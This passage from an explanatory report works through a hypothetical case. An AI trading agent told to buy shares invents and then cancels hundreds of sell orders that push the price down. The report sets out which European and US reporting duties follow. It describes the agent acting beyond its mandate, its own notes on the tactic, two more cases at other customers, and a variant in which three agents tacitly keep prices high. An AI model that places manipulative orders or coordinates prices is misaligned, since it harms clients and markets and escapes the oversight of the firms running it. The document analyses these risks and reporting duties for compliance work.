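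The 15-minute measuring period was also too long. A two-minute period with an automatic block would have stopped the agent after about 170 sell orders. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), an amendment sent to the Council in April, states that firms and regulators may assess signs of manipulation over periods shorter than a day, and that this is particularly relevant to algorithmic trading.

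The 99.3% cancellation rate justified the alert but not yet a report. Firms that continuously quote prices also cancel most of their orders, and under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), the listed indicators of manipulation aren't necessarily manipulation in themselves. The compliance officer's replay supplied the evidence needed for a report. The sell orders came in 12 bursts of about 150. After each burst, the price fell and the agent bought 5,000 shares, then cancelled most of the sell orders in that burst. The agent had an order to buy, so it had no obvious reason to offer shares for sale.

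The ban on misleading orders in Article 12 of MAR doesn't depend on intent, and it expressly covers orders and cancellations by algorithms. The April amendment describes layering and spoofing as involving orders with "no intention to be executed", so the firm might argue that an agent has no intentions. That argument is weak because the description only illustrates one kind of manipulation, and Article 12 doesn't let the Commission add a condition to the definition when it clarifies the indicators.

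### The first report

The main text of the firm's STOR could read:

> On 17 November 2026, between 10:02 and 10:24 (Paris time), the firm's AI agent placed 1,840 orders to sell the share. The agent cancelled 1,828 of them, the firm cancelled the other 12, and none traded. The agent had an instruction to buy 60,000 shares for a client, and did so in 12 trades at prices that fell from €20.00 to €19.78. Each purchase followed a burst of sell orders, most of which the agent then cancelled. The sell orders may have given a misleading signal of supply. The firm has found no instruction to sell, and no sign that the client knew of the orders. The agent runs on Model X, version 4.2, from Developer Y. The firm blocked the agent at 10:24 and revoked its trading key at 10:31. The firm does not yet know the cause, or whether other firms use the same version. The annex lists every order and trade.

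The firm writes that it "has found no instruction to sell" because on the first afternoon it can't be sure that there was none. It also lists the agent's cancellations separately from the 12 made by its risk officer. If it reported that the agent had cancelled all 1,840 orders, the regulator would find the error in the exchange's data and might trust the rest of the report less.

### Who owes a report

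| Rule | Report due? | Who reports, and by when | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOR | Yes | The Frankfurt firm, to the German regulator, BaFin, without delay | Reasonable suspicion of manipulation |
| STOR, trading venue | Yes, if it suspects manipulation | The Paris exchange, to the French markets regulator, without delay | The exchange has a separate duty |
| EU transaction reports | Yes | The Frankfurt firm, by the end of 18 November | They cover the 12 purchases but not the cancelled orders |
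| MiFID II, disorderly trading | Probably not | The exchange would report immediately | The price fell only 1.1% |
| DORA, technology incidents | No | Nobody | No service failed and no data changed |
| REMIT, energy trading | No | Nobody | A share is not an energy product |
| Suspicious activity report (SAR) | Probably not | The New York broker would have until 17 December | No sign of a crime so far |
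| FINRA Rule 4530(b) | Not on these facts | The New York broker, within 30 days of concluding that it broke a rule | No sign that the broker itself broke one |
| Regulation SCI | No | Nobody | It covers US exchanges and similar institutions, not ordinary brokers |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Nobody | Trading isn't a listed high-risk use, and the duty starts only in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | The developer would report | None of the listed serious harms occurred |
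| California's SB 53 | No | The developer would report | No death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | No | The developer would report | They start in January 2027, with a similar definition |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Unclear | The developer, "immediately" | The demand doesn't define an incident, and probably has no legal force |
| US federal practices | Voluntary | The firm or the developer | They list unauthorised financial transactions as an example |

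UK duties don't apply because neither the firm nor the exchange is there.

The Frankfurt firm has to report itself, because the duty under the European Commission's rules on STORs applies whatever the capacity in which a firm places an order, and so includes orders that its own agent invented. The firm names itself as the suspected person and must also identify the client behind the purchases. The pension fund therefore appears in a report about manipulation although it did nothing wrong, which is why the firm states in the report that it found no sign that the fund knew.

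MAR applies to conduct outside the EU that concerns shares traded in the EU, but the New York broker has no EU authority to send a STOR to. Article 16 of MAR assigns each reporting firm to the country where it has its registration, head office or branch, and the broker has none of these in the EU.

The broker still has to consider whether to file a SAR. The purchases cost about €1.2 million, far above the $5,000 minimum, so the decision depends on whether the activity is suspicious. A pension fund's purchase of shares is ordinary, and nothing yet indicates that anyone used the broker to commit a crime. The decision could change if the records showed that a Frankfurt trader had told the agent to push the price down.

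In that case, the broker probably couldn't use the exception for breaches already reported to the SEC or FINRA, because the trader works for another company. If the broker used the exception for some other breach, the rule in the eCFR would require it to keep a record of that decision for five years.

A SAR about an innocent client adds little, and a dated note of the broker's reasons for not filing is probably enough unless new evidence appears. The broker may still be tempted to file out of caution. Thompson Hine's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Compliance* notes that a handful of US brokers face enforcement and steep penalties each year for failing to file.

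The FINRA rule could apply even though the shares trade in Paris, because FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-32* includes breaches of foreign rules. But the Frankfurt company ran the agent, so the broker has something to report only if it broke a rule itself, for instance by failing to supervise how its clients' orders were handled. According to FINRA's *Rule 4530 Reporting Requirements*, the broker must judge this "on its own", so it can't wait for BaFin to decide the case.

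Secrecy rules limit what the two companies can tell each other. Because the Frankfurt company must keep the STOR secret, it sends the New York company only the orders and its account of what the agent did. If the New York company later files a SAR, US rules also restrict whom it can tell. Each company could then hold a secret report about the same 22 minutes, and only the authorities could combine them.

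### What the developer learns

At 16:00 the firm sends the developer the model version, the times and a description of the unrequested sell orders. It asks what the model wrote before each burst and whether other customers have seen anything similar. The developer doesn't learn that a STOR exists or whether a regulator is investigating.

The developer keeps its logs for 30 days, so without the firm's request it would delete them on 17 December. On Friday 20 November the developer replies that, before the second burst, the model had written that extra sell orders seemed to lower the price it paid. The developer has also found the same pattern at two other customers, which it doesn't name.

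The firm must send this to BaFin, because the Commission's rules require it to pass on any relevant information it learns after filing a STOR. The reply supports the explanation that the agent found the tactic without an instruction, although such reasoning isn't always reliable. BaFin also learns from the reply that there are two more cases, which the developer has no duty to report. Those customers will have to assess their own orders, but may not know this unless the developer warns them.

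The developer then has to repair the model without making the next case harder to find. If the developer trained the model not to write about moving prices, the model might keep placing the orders but stop mentioning why. For incidents during training, the federal practices include a warning against repairs that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect, according to the National Law Review. The same care makes sense after an incident in customer use.

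### First variant: a fault that costs the firm money

Suppose instead that the agent places no sell orders. It loses track of the exchange's confirmations and buys 180,000 shares in 36 trades. The pension fund takes the 60,000 it ordered. The firm has to sell the other 120,000 at an average loss of 25 cents a share, or €30,000 in total. The extra purchases are a small part of the day's trading and barely move the price.

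The compliance officer can trace the extra purchases to the lost confirmations and finds no misleading signal in the purchases, so the firm no longer has to file a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). It still has to record why it didn't report. The exchange has nothing to report either, because it saw one of its members buying steadily.

DORA doesn't apply, because no service failed and no data changed. A larger loss alone wouldn't change that. The New York broker has a full explanation for the trades and has broken no rule, so it doesn't have to file a SAR or report to FINRA. The AI laws don't apply either, because nobody suffered any of the harms they list.

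BaFin will still receive the routine reports of all 36 purchases by the next evening, but the reports won't show that 24 were mistakes. If the firm were British, it might have to tell the FCA under Principle 11, especially if the fault had exposed a serious weakness in its controls.

The firm notices the fault because it loses money. The developer learns of the fault only if the firm reports it, and other customers learn of it only if the developer warns them. The firm could also send a voluntary report to NIST. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. That would give firms a procedure for reporting such cases but would not require them to report.

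### Second variant: three normal agents and a high price

Now suppose that agents at three firms supply most of the quotes in the share. Each offers to sell at €20.03, although stronger competition would bring the price down to €20.01. The agents exchange no messages, stay within their limits and cancel no more orders than usual. The pension fund pays €1,200 extra for its 60,000 shares, too little to notice on one order.

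No firm has grounds for a STOR. The Commission's rules require suspicion to rest on facts, not speculation, and a firm can't tell by looking at its own agent whether €20.03 reflects weak competition or the risk of holding a share that few people trade. A regulator could still try to argue that the combined quotes meet Article 12's definition, which covers orders that hold a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Article 12 also covers people "acting in collaboration" to dominate supply or demand, but there is no sign of collaboration here.

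The other incident duties don't apply either, because no system failed and no agent acted outside its mandate. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA don't help, since there was no control incident.

Four outsiders could notice something:

- **The exchange** sees every quote, and could compare the gap between buying and selling prices with the gap in similar shares. It doesn't know which quotes come from agents or when each firm started using one.
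- **A large investor** could find that this share costs more to trade than others, but would see only its own trades.
- **The developer** might hold notes from all three agents about avoiding a price war, if they run on its model. It has no duty to look for them, and its contracts may not allow it to compare customers' data.
- **The markets regulator** can get the exchange's order data and ask all three firms about their software.

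The regulator is in the best position, though it may need data from several countries if the share also trades elsewhere. The European Commission's April amendment designates four trading venues, including Cboe Europe and Turquoise, as having a significant cross-border role in the supervision of market abuse in shares. Order data from such venues would let regulators see quotes that no single exchange has.

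A regulator that suspected a joint effect could ask each firm when it started using its agent, then check whether the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the third firm started. If it checked only the first few months, it might find nothing, since the rise in margins at German petrol stations took about a year to begin.
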